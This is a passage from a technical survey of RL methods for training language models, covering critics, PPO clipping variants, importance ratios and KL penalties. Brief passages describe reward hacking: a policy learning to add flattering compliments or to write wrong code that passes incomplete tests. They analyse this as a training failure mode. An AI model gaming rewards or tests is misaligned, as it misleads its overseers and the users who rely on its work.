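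The proposed alternative writes out its reasoning and then gives the partial solution a score from 0 to 10, which the program converts to a probability of success. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate, since the value of a partial solution depends on who will finish it. The researchers first fine-tuned the critic on examples written by GPT-5. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward of

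$$1 - (r - \hat v)^2$$

where $\hat v$ is its prediction and $r$ is the outcome. This second stage reduced its mean squared error from 0.137 to 0.051. GPT-5 itself, given the same prompt, had an error of 0.129, so general ability at mathematics did not make up for a lack of experience with this particular policy.

Choosing the best of several possible next steps is closer to what the policy update needs.

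| Possible next steps | Chance | Ordinary critic | Critic that writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

After training, the policy averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for PPO with the value pretraining of Yuan and colleagues, 50.2% for GRPO and 49.9% for RLOO. Much of the gain came from two benchmarks, and GRPO did best on another.

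Each iteration takes about 2.1 times as much computation as one of ordinary PPO. The paper argues that faster learning per iteration makes up for this, but it does not show how well the other methods would have done if they had used the extra computation for larger batches. Even the better critic chose the wrong step two-thirds of the time when there were eight options.

### Using the critic as the reward

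A critic that predicts success well could also replace the check for success. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) call this Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO) in *UNLOCKING THE CRITIC*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with ordinary PPO, froze its critic and continued training the policy with the critic's predictions as the reward.

The name RFPO is misleading, because its first stage used about 560,000 automatically checked answers. A typical second-stage run used fewer answers, about 307,000 (300 steps of 1,024). RFPO therefore moves the checking to an earlier stage, and it saves effort only if the critic stays useful for long enough or across several runs.

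The frozen critic's scores separated correct answers from incorrect ones well. Li and colleagues measured how often it scored a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. It did so about 96% of the time across all problems and about 84% of the time among answers to the same problem. After only 256 tokens, the overall figure was already about 96%, but the figure within one problem was close to the 50% expected by chance. At that point, the scores reflected how hard each problem was but barely indicated which attempt would succeed.

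It also gave longer answers lower scores, even among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, where score and length had a correlation of −0.43. A policy rewarded with the raw score learned to stop reasoning. Li and colleagues therefore subtracted a correction $b(\ell)$ for length $\ell$ and turned the result into a yes-or-no reward:

$$\hat r = 1 \ \text{ if } \ V - b(\ell) > \tau, \qquad \hat r = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

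They fitted the correction and the threshold τ on 512 checked answers, and the resulting yes-or-no reward matched the automatic check on 93.4% of them. When they instead used the corrected score as a continuous reward, the policy at first did better than PPO with real checks but later lost the gain. With the yes-or-no reward, raising an answer's score further above the threshold does not increase its reward.

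The paper reports that this version matched PPO with real checks when answers could have up to 5,120 tokens. With a limit of 4,096, about half of the training answers were unfinished, but the critic could still score them. At that limit, the policy did better than under PPO, and training took 19% fewer GPU-hours.

### From automatic checks to preference scores

These language model experiments relied on automatic checks, either directly or through a critic trained on them. Pan and colleagues warn that explained variance may behave differently with learned reward models. Some of the other findings depend on features that preference scores lack.

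A reward model's continuous scores rarely tie, whereas right-or-wrong rewards often do. This favours small groups without a critic, because even two answers usually produce an update. However, the difference between their scores may be an error of the reward model.

Subtracting the group mean also removes any arbitrary offset between a reward model's scores for different prompts, whereas a critic has to learn that offset for each prompt. Initializing the critic from the reward model should help, but the critic can still misestimate the offset on new prompts, and explained variance measured within a prompt would not reveal those errors.

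Whether a critic helps in ordinary RLHF also seems to depend on answer length. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, the summaries and dialogue answers were short, and a learned critic did no better than a running average of past rewards. A critic is more useful when an assistant works through many turns before anyone judges the result, because sampling then takes a lot of compute and one score has to cover thousands of tokens.

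Critics can receive hidden information in RLHF too, but usually not a correct answer. The other answers to the prompt and their scores meet the condition for an unbiased gradient, as does a list of grading criteria written in advance, but a reward model's written comments on the answer being trained do not. Some designs would need changes to fit a reward model's open-ended scale. The critic that writes rates the chance of success from 0 to 10, and Venkatraman and colleagues trained theirs to classify outcomes as right or wrong.

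A more accurate critic might make exploitation of the reward model worse. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to the score of any answer that ends with a compliment to the user. A good critic learns to predict that gain and credits the tokens of the compliment, while a group baseline spreads the credit over the whole answer. The policy could therefore learn to add compliments faster with the critic. RFPO's continuous reward is an example of a frozen, learned score that a policy can exploit. RFPO's remedy is hard to apply to preferences because they have no natural boundary between right and wrong.

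A fair test on preference data would compare RLOO with PPO at several batch sizes, using the same reward model for both. PPO would use a pretrained critic and λ at or near 1, and its compute total would include the critic's pretraining. People would judge the final answers, since the reward model's score could rise faster because of either better answers or faster exploitation of the reward model's errors.

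## Limiting the size of each policy update

The policy gradient is correct only for answers generated by the current policy, whether the advantages come from a critic or from other samples. After a single update, the stored answers come from an older policy. Generating new answers before every gradient step would be slow, so most training programs reuse slightly outdated ones, correct for the change in probability, and limit how far one batch can move the policy.

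### How answers go out of date

Generation usually takes longer than a gradient step, so PPO programs take several steps on each batch. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, gives two to six passes as a typical range and warns that after about six the policy has moved too far from the one that generated the answers. Even within one pass, if the program updates the policy after each minibatch, only the first minibatch comes from the current policy.

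Running generation and training at the same time also makes answers stale. Suppose one group of GPUs needs 60 seconds to generate a batch and another 40 seconds to train on it. If the groups take turns, each batch takes 100 seconds. If they overlap, each batch takes 60 seconds, but the policy has changed by the time training on that batch begins. Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) studied this overlapping schedule for preference training in *Asynchronous RLHF*. Lambert writes that keeping every answer fully up to date slows training substantially. Waiting for the longest answer in a batch takes the most time with reasoning models, whose answers can exceed 10,000 tokens.

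Developers usually cap the delay between generating an answer and training on it. *s³* (2026), a recipe for training language models to work in groups, accepts answers from policies up to four updates old.

A token's probability can differ between generation and training even when the weights are identical. Developers use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients, and the two differ in their low-level code, number formats and how they divide work among GPUs. In *s³*, for example, part of the generation uses 8-bit weights, while training uses 16-bit numbers. The rounding errors differ, so a token might have a probability of 0.30 in one program and 0.29 in the other. These differences add up over thousands of tokens.

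### Correcting old samples with importance ratios

A program can estimate an average under the current policy from an older policy's answers if it weights each answer by how much its probability has changed:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[f(y)] = \sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\,f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\,f(y)\right]$$

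The fraction is the importance ratio. In the earlier three-token example, one gradient step changed the probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.524, 0.228 and 0.248, so the ratios are 1.048, 0.76 and 1.24. The rewards are 1, 0 and 2. The old policy's samples have an average reward of 0.90. Weighting each reward by its ratio changes the average to 0.5 × 1.048 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.24 × 2 = 1.02, which is the new policy's expected reward.

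For a full answer, the exact ratio is the product of the ratios of all its tokens. If each of 200 tokens becomes 2% more probable, the answer's ratio is 1.02²⁰⁰ ≈ 52. If each becomes 2% less probable, it is about 0.018. A few answers with very large ratios could then dominate the batch. PPO and GRPO avoid this by correcting each token separately:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

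This reduces the noise but adds some bias, because it ignores how much more or less likely the current policy is to produce the text before token $t$. The gradient of $\rho_t$ is $\rho_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. At the first step on a fresh batch, all ratios are 1, so the update is the ordinary policy gradient.

### From trust regions to clipping

Separate token corrections are accurate only while the two policies are close. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked out how the error grows with distance. They began with an exact result. The new policy's expected reward equals the old policy's, plus the old policy's advantages averaged over the new policy's actions and added up over the states it visits. A program has samples only of the states that the old policy visited, so they used those instead. The resulting surrogate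 objective $L$ has the correct value and gradient at the old policy. Further away, the true objective can fall below it by at most a penalty:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma\,\max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here γ is the discount factor. An update that raises the right-hand side above the old policy's expected reward is certain to improve the policy. But the penalty is too large for this guarantee to be used directly. With γ at 0.99 and advantages of at most 1, $C$ is 39,600, so a divergence of only 0.001 gives a penalty of about 40. With γ at 1, as is usual in RLHF, $C$ is infinite.

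*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the bound by treating the whole answer as a single action. The policy then has no later states to change, so the surrogate is already exact on average. Large updates are still risky because the ratios of whole answers are so noisy that a limited sample may give a poor estimate of that average.

In practice, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) replaces the penalty with a constraint. It maximizes the surrogate while keeping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies below a fixed limit, and the policies within that limit form the trust region. Each update requires approximately solving a constrained problem, which is more complicated than taking an ordinary gradient step. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) also points out that TRPO does not work with dropout, which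 randomly switches off parts of a network during training, or with parameters shared between the policy and the critic.

PPO uses ordinary gradient steps on a modified objective:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit, which is 0.8 or 1.2 when ε is 0.2. Under RLOO, answers A and D about the blue sky had advantages of +1.667 and −1.667. The table shows PPO's objective for a token from each answer after the token's probability has changed.

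| Advantage | Ratio | Ratio × advantage | Clipped ratio × advantage | Objective | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.667 | 1.35 | 2.25 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Zero |
| −1.667 | 1.35 | −2.25 | −2.0 | −2.25 | Lowers the token's probability |
| +1.667 | 0.70 | 1.17 | 1.33 | 1.17 | Raises the token's probability |
| −1.667 | 0.70 | −1.17 | −1.33 | −1.33 | Zero |

In the first row, the token is good and its probability has already risen by 35%. The clipped value is a constant, so its gradient is zero. In the second row, the token is bad but has become more probable, perhaps because updates for other tokens changed the same parameters. Clipping would remove the gradient that corrects this, but taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped values keeps it. A token therefore stops contributing to the gradient only when its probability has already moved far enough in the desired direction.

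Clipping does not strictly limit how far the policy can move. One large step can raise a token's ratio from 1.1 to 1.5, and gradients from other tokens can then move it further. A token with an advantage of −1.667 whose probability has risen tenfold gets a weight of 16.7, which could dominate the update. Some programs therefore use a second limit for tokens with negative advantages. According to Lambert, verl, a widely used open-source training library, sets this limit at a ratio of 3 by default. Above that ratio, these tokens have no gradient.

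Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs per task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result on each task scored 1. Clipping with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. The best average with a KL penalty was 0.74, from a version that doubled the penalty's weight when the divergence was too far above a target and halved it when the divergence was too far below. Without any limit, the average was −0.39, largely because of a very low score on one task. These policies were small networks that started with random behaviour, so the results are little evidence of how much a competent language model needs the clip.

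### Changing what the limit applies to

PPO's limits restrict rare tokens more than common ones in absolute terms. With an upper limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, a token with probability 0.50 can rise to 0.60 before its gradient disappears, but a token at 0.010 can rise only to 0.012. The ratio resets to 1 with each new batch, so if every batch moved a useful token exactly to the limit, raising its probability from 0.01 to 0.50 would take 22 batches.

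DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. The same increase then takes 16 batches. The aim is to encourage exploration by letting an unusual but successful step become common sooner.

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses one ratio for the entire answer. It averages the logarithms of the $T$ token ratios:

$$\rho(\theta) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \rho_t(\theta)\right)$$

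GSPO usually limits its ratio to between about 0.9997 and 1.0004. If one token in a good 1,000-token answer has a ratio of 1.35 and the rest stay at 1, PPO clips that token, which then contributes no gradient. GSPO's ratio is 1.0003, within its limits, so it trains on the whole answer. If every token instead has a ratio of 1.001, PPO clips nothing, although the answer has become 2.7 times as probable. GSPO's ratio is then 1.001, above its upper limit, so the whole answer contributes no gradient.

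GSPO's ratio therefore works mainly as a test of how much the answer's probability has changed. It hardly corrects the average, because it is only 1.001 in the second case, where the exact importance ratio is 2.7. The test also allows larger changes for longer answers. At the upper limit, a 1,000-token answer has become about 1.5 times as probable, and a 10,000-token answer about 55 times as probable.

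Lambert gives two reasons for using one ratio per answer instead of one per token. First, the reward applies to the whole answer, so the correction should too. Second, token ratios can be unstable in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. This instability can let a single extreme ratio dominate an update, or cause clipping to remove scattered tokens from an otherwise useful answer.

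Clipped importance sampling policy optimization (CISPO), from the Chinese company MiniMax, keeps token ratios but clips only the weight on the gradient:

$$\text{update for token } t = \mathrm{clip}\big(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}\big)\,\hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

CISPO treats the clipped ratio as a constant when computing the gradient. With an upper limit of 2.0, a token with an advantage of 1.667 has a weight of 2.25 at a ratio of 1.35, and 3.33 instead of 5 at a ratio of 3. PPO would give the token no gradient in either case. CISPO therefore keeps learning from rare tokens that have quickly become more probable, such as the first word of a correction in a chain of reasoning. However, it limits only each token's weight, not how far the policy can move, so the learning rate and the number of passes over the data matter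 more.

Lambert's comparison of these methods, which he adapted from a table by Marek and Ryabinin, includes the following settings.

| Method | What the ratio covers | Range | Effect outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | One token | 0.8 to 1.2 | No gradient if the token has already moved in the desired direction |
| DAPO | One token | 0.8 to 1.28 | Same as PPO |
| GSPO | Whole answer, averaged per token | 0.9997 to 1.0004 | Same rule, applied to the whole answer |
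| CISPO | One token | 0 to 2.0 | Weight stays at the limit |
| IcePop | One token | 0.5 to 5.0 | No gradient |

GSPO and CISPO came from organisations training very large mixture-of-experts models. Lambert notes that researchers have studied them less in small experiments, where they may help less. A developer training a conventional 7-billion-parameter model on short answers has little reason to expect the same benefit.

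Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Importance Sampling*, tested a smoother limit on preference data. Their method, rejection-gated policy optimization (RGPO), replaces the ratio in the objective with a gate between 0 and 1:

$$g(\rho) = \sigma\big(k(\rho - 1)\big), \qquad \text{weight on the gradient} = \rho\,g'(\rho)$$

When $k = 4$, the weight is 1.0 at a ratio of 1, 0.86 at 1.35 and 0.14 at 2, so it shrinks gradually instead of dropping to zero at a fixed limit.

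Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the HH-RLHF dialogue data in three runs. RGPO earned 14.8% more reward than PPO and ended with a 16.0% lower KL divergence from the reference model. This version's gate also used the ratio to the reference model, so the results do not isolate the benefit of a smooth limit. Higher reward may also come from exploiting the reward model.

Unlike PPO's minimum, the gate weights good and bad tokens the same way, so a bad token that has become three times as probable gets a weight of only 0.004 when it most needs correcting. The paper also wrongly claims that PPO's gradient continues when a bad token's ratio falls below 0.8. The gradient is zero there, as the last row of the table of PPO cases shows.

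### When the generating and training programs disagree

Policy updates and software differences both change a token's probability, and a single ratio mixes the two effects. Suppose the generating program gave a token a probability of 0.20, and the training program, with the same weights, gives it 0.30. After several gradient steps, the training program gives it 0.33. The updates raised the probability by only 10%, but dividing 0.33 by 0.20 gives a ratio of 1.65, and PPO clips it if the token's advantage is positive.

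Lambert describes a way to keep the effects separate. Before the first gradient step, the training program recalculates the probability of every stored token. The policy ratio is then 0.33/0.30 = 1.10, which PPO clips as usual. The mismatch ratio is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, and it multiplies the loss as a fixed weight:

$$w_t = \min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{generate}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\ C\right)$$

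Truncated importance sampling caps each token's weight at $C$, often 2, to prevent a rare token from getting an enormous weight. If the two programs gave a token probabilities of 0.05 and 0.01, its weight would be 2 instead of 5. The cap reduces noise but adds a small bias. The main open-source training libraries offer the correction, which requires one additional pass through the stored answers.

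IcePop instead drops tokens with extreme ratios. *s³* uses IcePop but reports that dropping tokens introduces a bias that accumulates during training. To correct this bias, it adds score centering, from *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026).

Score centering repairs the identity that makes baselines harmless. When the current policy samples the tokens, the average gradient of the log-probability is zero. When another distribution $\mu$ samples them, it is not:

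$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim \mu}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v)\big] = \sum_v \mu(v)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v) = -\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

Suppose the training program gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, while the generating program gives them 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. If all three tokens have an advantage of 1, none is better than the others, so the average gradient for the logits should be zero. Instead, it is (0.02, −0.01, −0.01), which pulls the policy towards the generating program's probabilities. A negative average advantage would push it away from them.

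A group baseline does not remove this drift, because it only makes the average advantage zero over all answers to a prompt. Answers that share a good opening still have a positive average advantage after that opening. Score centering removes the drift by subtracting the average gradient from each token's gradient. The exact calculation requires the generating program's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, so in practice the program stores probabilities only for the most likely tokens and approximates the rest.

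Marek and Ryabinin tested score centering on a 0.6-billion-parameter model that solved arithmetic puzzles and on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that solved mathematics problems. They report that the method matched or exceeded the best corrections based on importance ratios and that combining the two could improve results further.

### Does clipping matter when answers are fresh?

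Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, removed the importance ratio and the clip from GRPO. They kept the group-based advantages and the KL penalty and called the result REINFORCE with group relative advantage (RGRA). They trained three small models on 1,800 GSM8K problems, with eight answers per problem and at most 512 tokens per answer. They tested each model on nine benchmarks.

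| Starting model | GRPO, average on English mathematics | RGRA, average on English mathematics | Benchmarks on which RGRA scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 25.6 | 26.5 | 7 of 9 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.3 | 38.3 | 6 of 9 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 20.1 | 20.2 | 4 of 9 |

RGRA scored higher in 17 of the 27 comparisons and lower in nine, with one tie. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in six. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that removing the clip improves a model, but it does show that training on these short answers can work without the clip.

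Removing negative advantages had a much stronger effect in the same study. When Carrino and colleagues trained the smallest model only on answers that scored above the group's average, its reward and answer length collapsed within 20 steps. The model's average score on English mathematics fell from 19.8 before training to 17.0. GRPO's clip was in place but did not prevent the collapse.

The clip can matter more when the policy moves further within each batch. It has no effect with a single gradient step on fresh answers, as in *DeepSeekMath*. In Ahmadian and colleagues' RLHF runs, it affected less than 5% of the loss.

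Large or asynchronous runs are different. Marek and Ryabinin cite earlier work in which software mismatch alone lowered performance or made the reward collapse, and *s³* combines IcePop, score centering and a limit on the age of answers. These results show that training needs some protection when the generating and training policies differ, but they are not a direct test of PPO's clip. The clip may be a poor form of protection because it can discard tokens before the policy has changed.

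A developer can reasonably leave out the clip in ordinary RLHF with short answers, one gradient step per batch, and closely matched generation and training software. A limit becomes more important when the developer reuses batches several times, trains on older answers, or generates answers with lower-precision weights.

### Signs that updates are too large

The clipped fraction is the share of tokens for which the clip changes the loss. Lambert suggests 5–30% as a healthy range and regards 0% or more than 50% as a warning, though he presents these numbers only as illustrations. A value of 0% is normal with one gradient step per batch. With several steps, it may mean the program is comparing the old probabilities with themselves, which keeps every ratio near 1. A value above 50% means the policy is changing too fast.

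The clipped fraction leaves out some large changes. In Lambert's sample program, a bad token at a ratio of 1.35 does not count, because PPO leaves its gradient in place. Plotting the highest and lowest ratios, or the range that contains 98% of them, shows these cases. Half the average of the squared log ratios approximates the KL divergence between the old and current policies. For example, if the log ratios are typically about 0.1 in size, the estimate is about 0.005. A sudden jump in this estimate from one pass to the next means that the step was too large.

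The best time to check for mismatch is before the first gradient step on a batch. At that point, any spread in the ratios of the training program's probabilities to those stored during generation comes from older weights or software differences. Including only answers generated with the current weights isolates the effect of the software. The spread should stay roughly constant during training, and steady growth is a reason to use higher precision for generation.

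The entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities normally falls slowly during training. A sudden drop towards zero means the policy has begun to give nearly the same answer every time. The rewards within a group then become nearly equal, so the gradient shrinks and the policy may not recover. A sudden rise is worth investigating too, because large updates that make bad tokens less likely can shift probability to tokens that no one has scored.

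If several of these measures change together, the simplest remedies are to make fewer passes over each batch, lower the learning rate, and copy new weights to the generating program more often. Changing the batch size may require readjusting the clip range. Lambert notes that clipping ties PPO's effective step size to the batch size, so adjusting the learning rate alone cannot fully compensate for the change.

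## Keeping the model close to its starting point

Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy, but after thousands of batches the policy can still be far from its starting point. The KL penalty in the RLHF objective applies to this total distance because it compares the current policy with the reference model.

### Why a learned reward needs a restraint

A reward model learns from a limited set of compared answers. It scores similar answers fairly reliably but can be badly wrong about others. The policy gradient raises the probability of any answer that scores above the baseline, even if the reward model has overrated it. Training therefore tends to move the policy towards the answers that the reward model overrates most. Liu, Shi and Sun justify the penalty on the grounds that the policy may otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

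An automatic check that accepts only right answers does not have this problem, even when those answers are very unlike the reference model's. Lambert notes that KL penalties have become less common as developers have moved to verifiable rewards, and that many training recipes for reasoning models leave them out. But a check can have gaps. A wrong program can pass unit tests that omit an important case, and a policy can learn to write such programs just as it can learn to exploit a reward model.

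Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to encourage varied output. In their style tasks, it was part of the task definition. Labelers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is the average reward minus β times the divergence:

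$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Writing the reward as $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$ puts everything under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, turns them into a probability distribution:

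$$\pi^{\star}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\star}\big)$$

Only the last term depends on the policy, and it is zero when $\pi = \pi^{\star}$ and negative otherwise. So $\pi^{\star}$ is the best policy, with objective value $\beta \log Z(x)$. DPO starts from the same formula for $\pi^{\star}$.

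Suppose there are only two possible answers, with scores of 2.0 and 1.0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. The best policy then gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of $\sigma(1/\beta)$.

| β | Probability of the better answer | Average reward | KL divergence from the reference | Chance that two samples are the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 1.500 | 0 | 50% |
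| 1 | 0.731 | 1.731 | 0.111 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 1.881 | 0.328 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 2.000 | 0.693 | 99.99% |

The penalty can keep a third, worthless answer rare even when the reward model wrongly scores it at 5.0. The reference model gives this answer a probability of 0.001 and divides the rest equally between the other two. The best policy produces the worthless answer 2.9% of the time at β = 1, 42% of the time at β = 0.5 and almost always at β = 0.1. The worthless answer becomes more likely than the one that scores 2.0 when β falls below about 0.48. The larger β is, the larger the score advantage a rare answer needs to become common. Because the penalty depends only on the probabilities, it also holds back a rare answer that really is excellent.

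### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula for $\pi^{\star}$ as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior (the beliefs before seeing the evidence), the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence for each answer, and $\pi^{\star}$ is the posterior (the updated beliefs). In the two-answer example, the prior odds are 1 to 1. At β = 0.5, the evidence favours the better answer by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, so the posterior odds are 7.4 to 1. With a smaller β, the same difference in score counts as stronger evidence.

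Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward model and perfect exploration, so it is a separate problem from exploiting errors in the reward. For example, if a perfect reward model rated one poem slightly above all others, a user who asked for five poems would get that one five times.

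"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" also argues that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Its reasons are that maximising reward without a KL term damages language models, and that some methods that work well minimise a divergence and are not reinforcement learning. It concludes that the KL term accounts for the success of RLHF. That conclusion is too broad, since many later models trained successfully on verifiable rewards without the term. The Bayesian view is more useful for choosing a target, because it separates whether the target policy $\pi^{\star}$ is one anyone wants from whether training gets close to it. Policy gradients remain one way of approaching the target.

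Training can stop well short of the best reward achievable at a given KL divergence from the reference model. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated this optimum by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. After 2 million training samples, their policies were still clearly below the optimum, although longer training closed most of the gap.

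### Inside the reward or in the loss

An algorithm can subtract the penalty from the reward before calculating advantages, or add it to the loss as a separate term. According to Lambert, PPO usually subtracts a penalty from each token's reward, RLOO subtracts the sum of the answer's token penalties from the answer's score, and GRPO adds a penalty for each token to the loss.

When the penalty is in the reward, a token's advantage also reflects how far the policy diverges from the reference model at later tokens. Suppose the policy and the reference model both choose "a" or "b" as the first token with equal probability. After "a", the policy's next-token probabilities have a divergence of 0.5 from the reference model's, and after "b" they have none. The total divergence is then 0.5 times the probability of "a", plus any divergence at the first token. Choosing "a" less often would reduce the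 total. A penalty in the reward pushes the policy to do this, because answers that begin with "a" receive a larger penalty on average. A loss term calculated separately at each token has zero gradient at the first token, where the policy matches the reference model, so it can reduce the divergence after "a" but cannot make the policy choose "a" less often.

The two placements also interact differently with GRPO's division by the spread of the scores. If the penalty is in the loss, the division applies to the reward alone. Treating the spread $s$ as a fixed number, the program maximises

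$$\frac{r}{s} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{s}\big(r - s\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big)$$

so the penalty's strength relative to the original reward is $s\beta$. For the four answers about the blue sky, $s$ was 0.901, which changes little. For four answers with scores of 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99, $s$ is 0.007, and the effective penalty is about 140 times weaker than β suggests. GRPO therefore relaxes the restraint in the same cases in which it magnifies small errors in the reward model.

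When the penalty is part of the reward, its size also depends on the answer's length. Suppose a policy's divergence from its starting point averages 0.02 per token. The total divergence is then 4 for an answer of 200 tokens and 8 for one of 400. With β at 0.05, the longer answer loses an extra 0.2 points. GRPO's original loss divides each answer's penalty by the answer's length, so the longer answer gets no extra penalty.

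### Estimating the divergence and its gradient

Programs have to estimate the KL divergence from samples. Let $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ be the ratio of the two probabilities for a token or answer that the current policy sampled. Programmers commonly use three formulas:

$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

The average of $k_1$ is exactly the divergence, but individual values can be negative and vary widely. $k_2$ is never negative and varies less, but its average is slightly wrong. $k_3$ adds $u - 1$ to $k_1$, which makes it never negative and keeps its average exact because $u - 1$ averages zero. It is therefore often the best estimate of the divergence, and *DeepSeekMath* used it in GRPO's loss.

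A good estimate of a quantity can still have the wrong gradient. The average of $k_3$ depends on the parameters in two ways, through the formula and through the probabilities with which the policy draws its samples. Automatic differentiation of a loss treats the samples as given, so it follows only the formula. The correct gradient of the divergence is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[-\log u \;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

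whereas differentiating the three formulas gives

$$\nabla_\theta k_1 = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta, \qquad \nabla_\theta k_2 = -\log u\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta, \qquad \nabla_\theta k_3 = (1-u)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$$

The gradient of $k_1$ is zero on average, by the same identity that lets a baseline be subtracted without adding bias, so using $k_1$ as a loss adds noise without keeping the model close to the reference. The value of $k_2$ is the only one of the three that is biased, but its gradient is correct on average. The average gradient of $k_3$ is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, the divergence in the opposite direction.

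In the two-answer example, the reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and the best policy for β = 1 gives them probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269.

| Formula | Average value | Standard deviation of one sample | Average gradient for the better answer's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.111 | – | 0.197 |
| $k_1$ | 0.111 | 0.443 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | 0.104 | 0.053 | 0.197 |
| $k_3$ | 0.111 | 0.078 | 0.231 |

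Here $k_3$ is only 18% off, but the error grows as the policy drifts. For an answer that has become 500 times as probable as under the reference model, the correct weight on the gradient is log 500 ≈ 6.2, while $k_3$ gives 0.998. For one that has become a million times as probable, the correct weight is 13.8 and $k_3$ still gives about 1. When the policy exploits an error in the reward model, a formerly rare answer typically becomes common, so the weight from $k_3$ stops growing in the cases where restraint matters most.

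It can also give too much weight to answers that have become rare. With the policy for β = 0.1, the worse answer has a probability of about 0.000045, so only 2.3% of batches of 512 samples contain it. When it appears, $u$ is about 11,000, and that sample dominates the update.

Putting $k_1$ in the reward avoids these errors because the program then treats the penalty as a constant and multiplies it by the gradient of the log-probability, as the correct formula requires. Using $k_2$ in the loss gives the same average gradient if the whole answer counts as one action, but applying it token by token leaves out the effect of early tokens on later drift. Both methods assume that the samples come from the current model. Samples from an earlier version also need an importance ratio.

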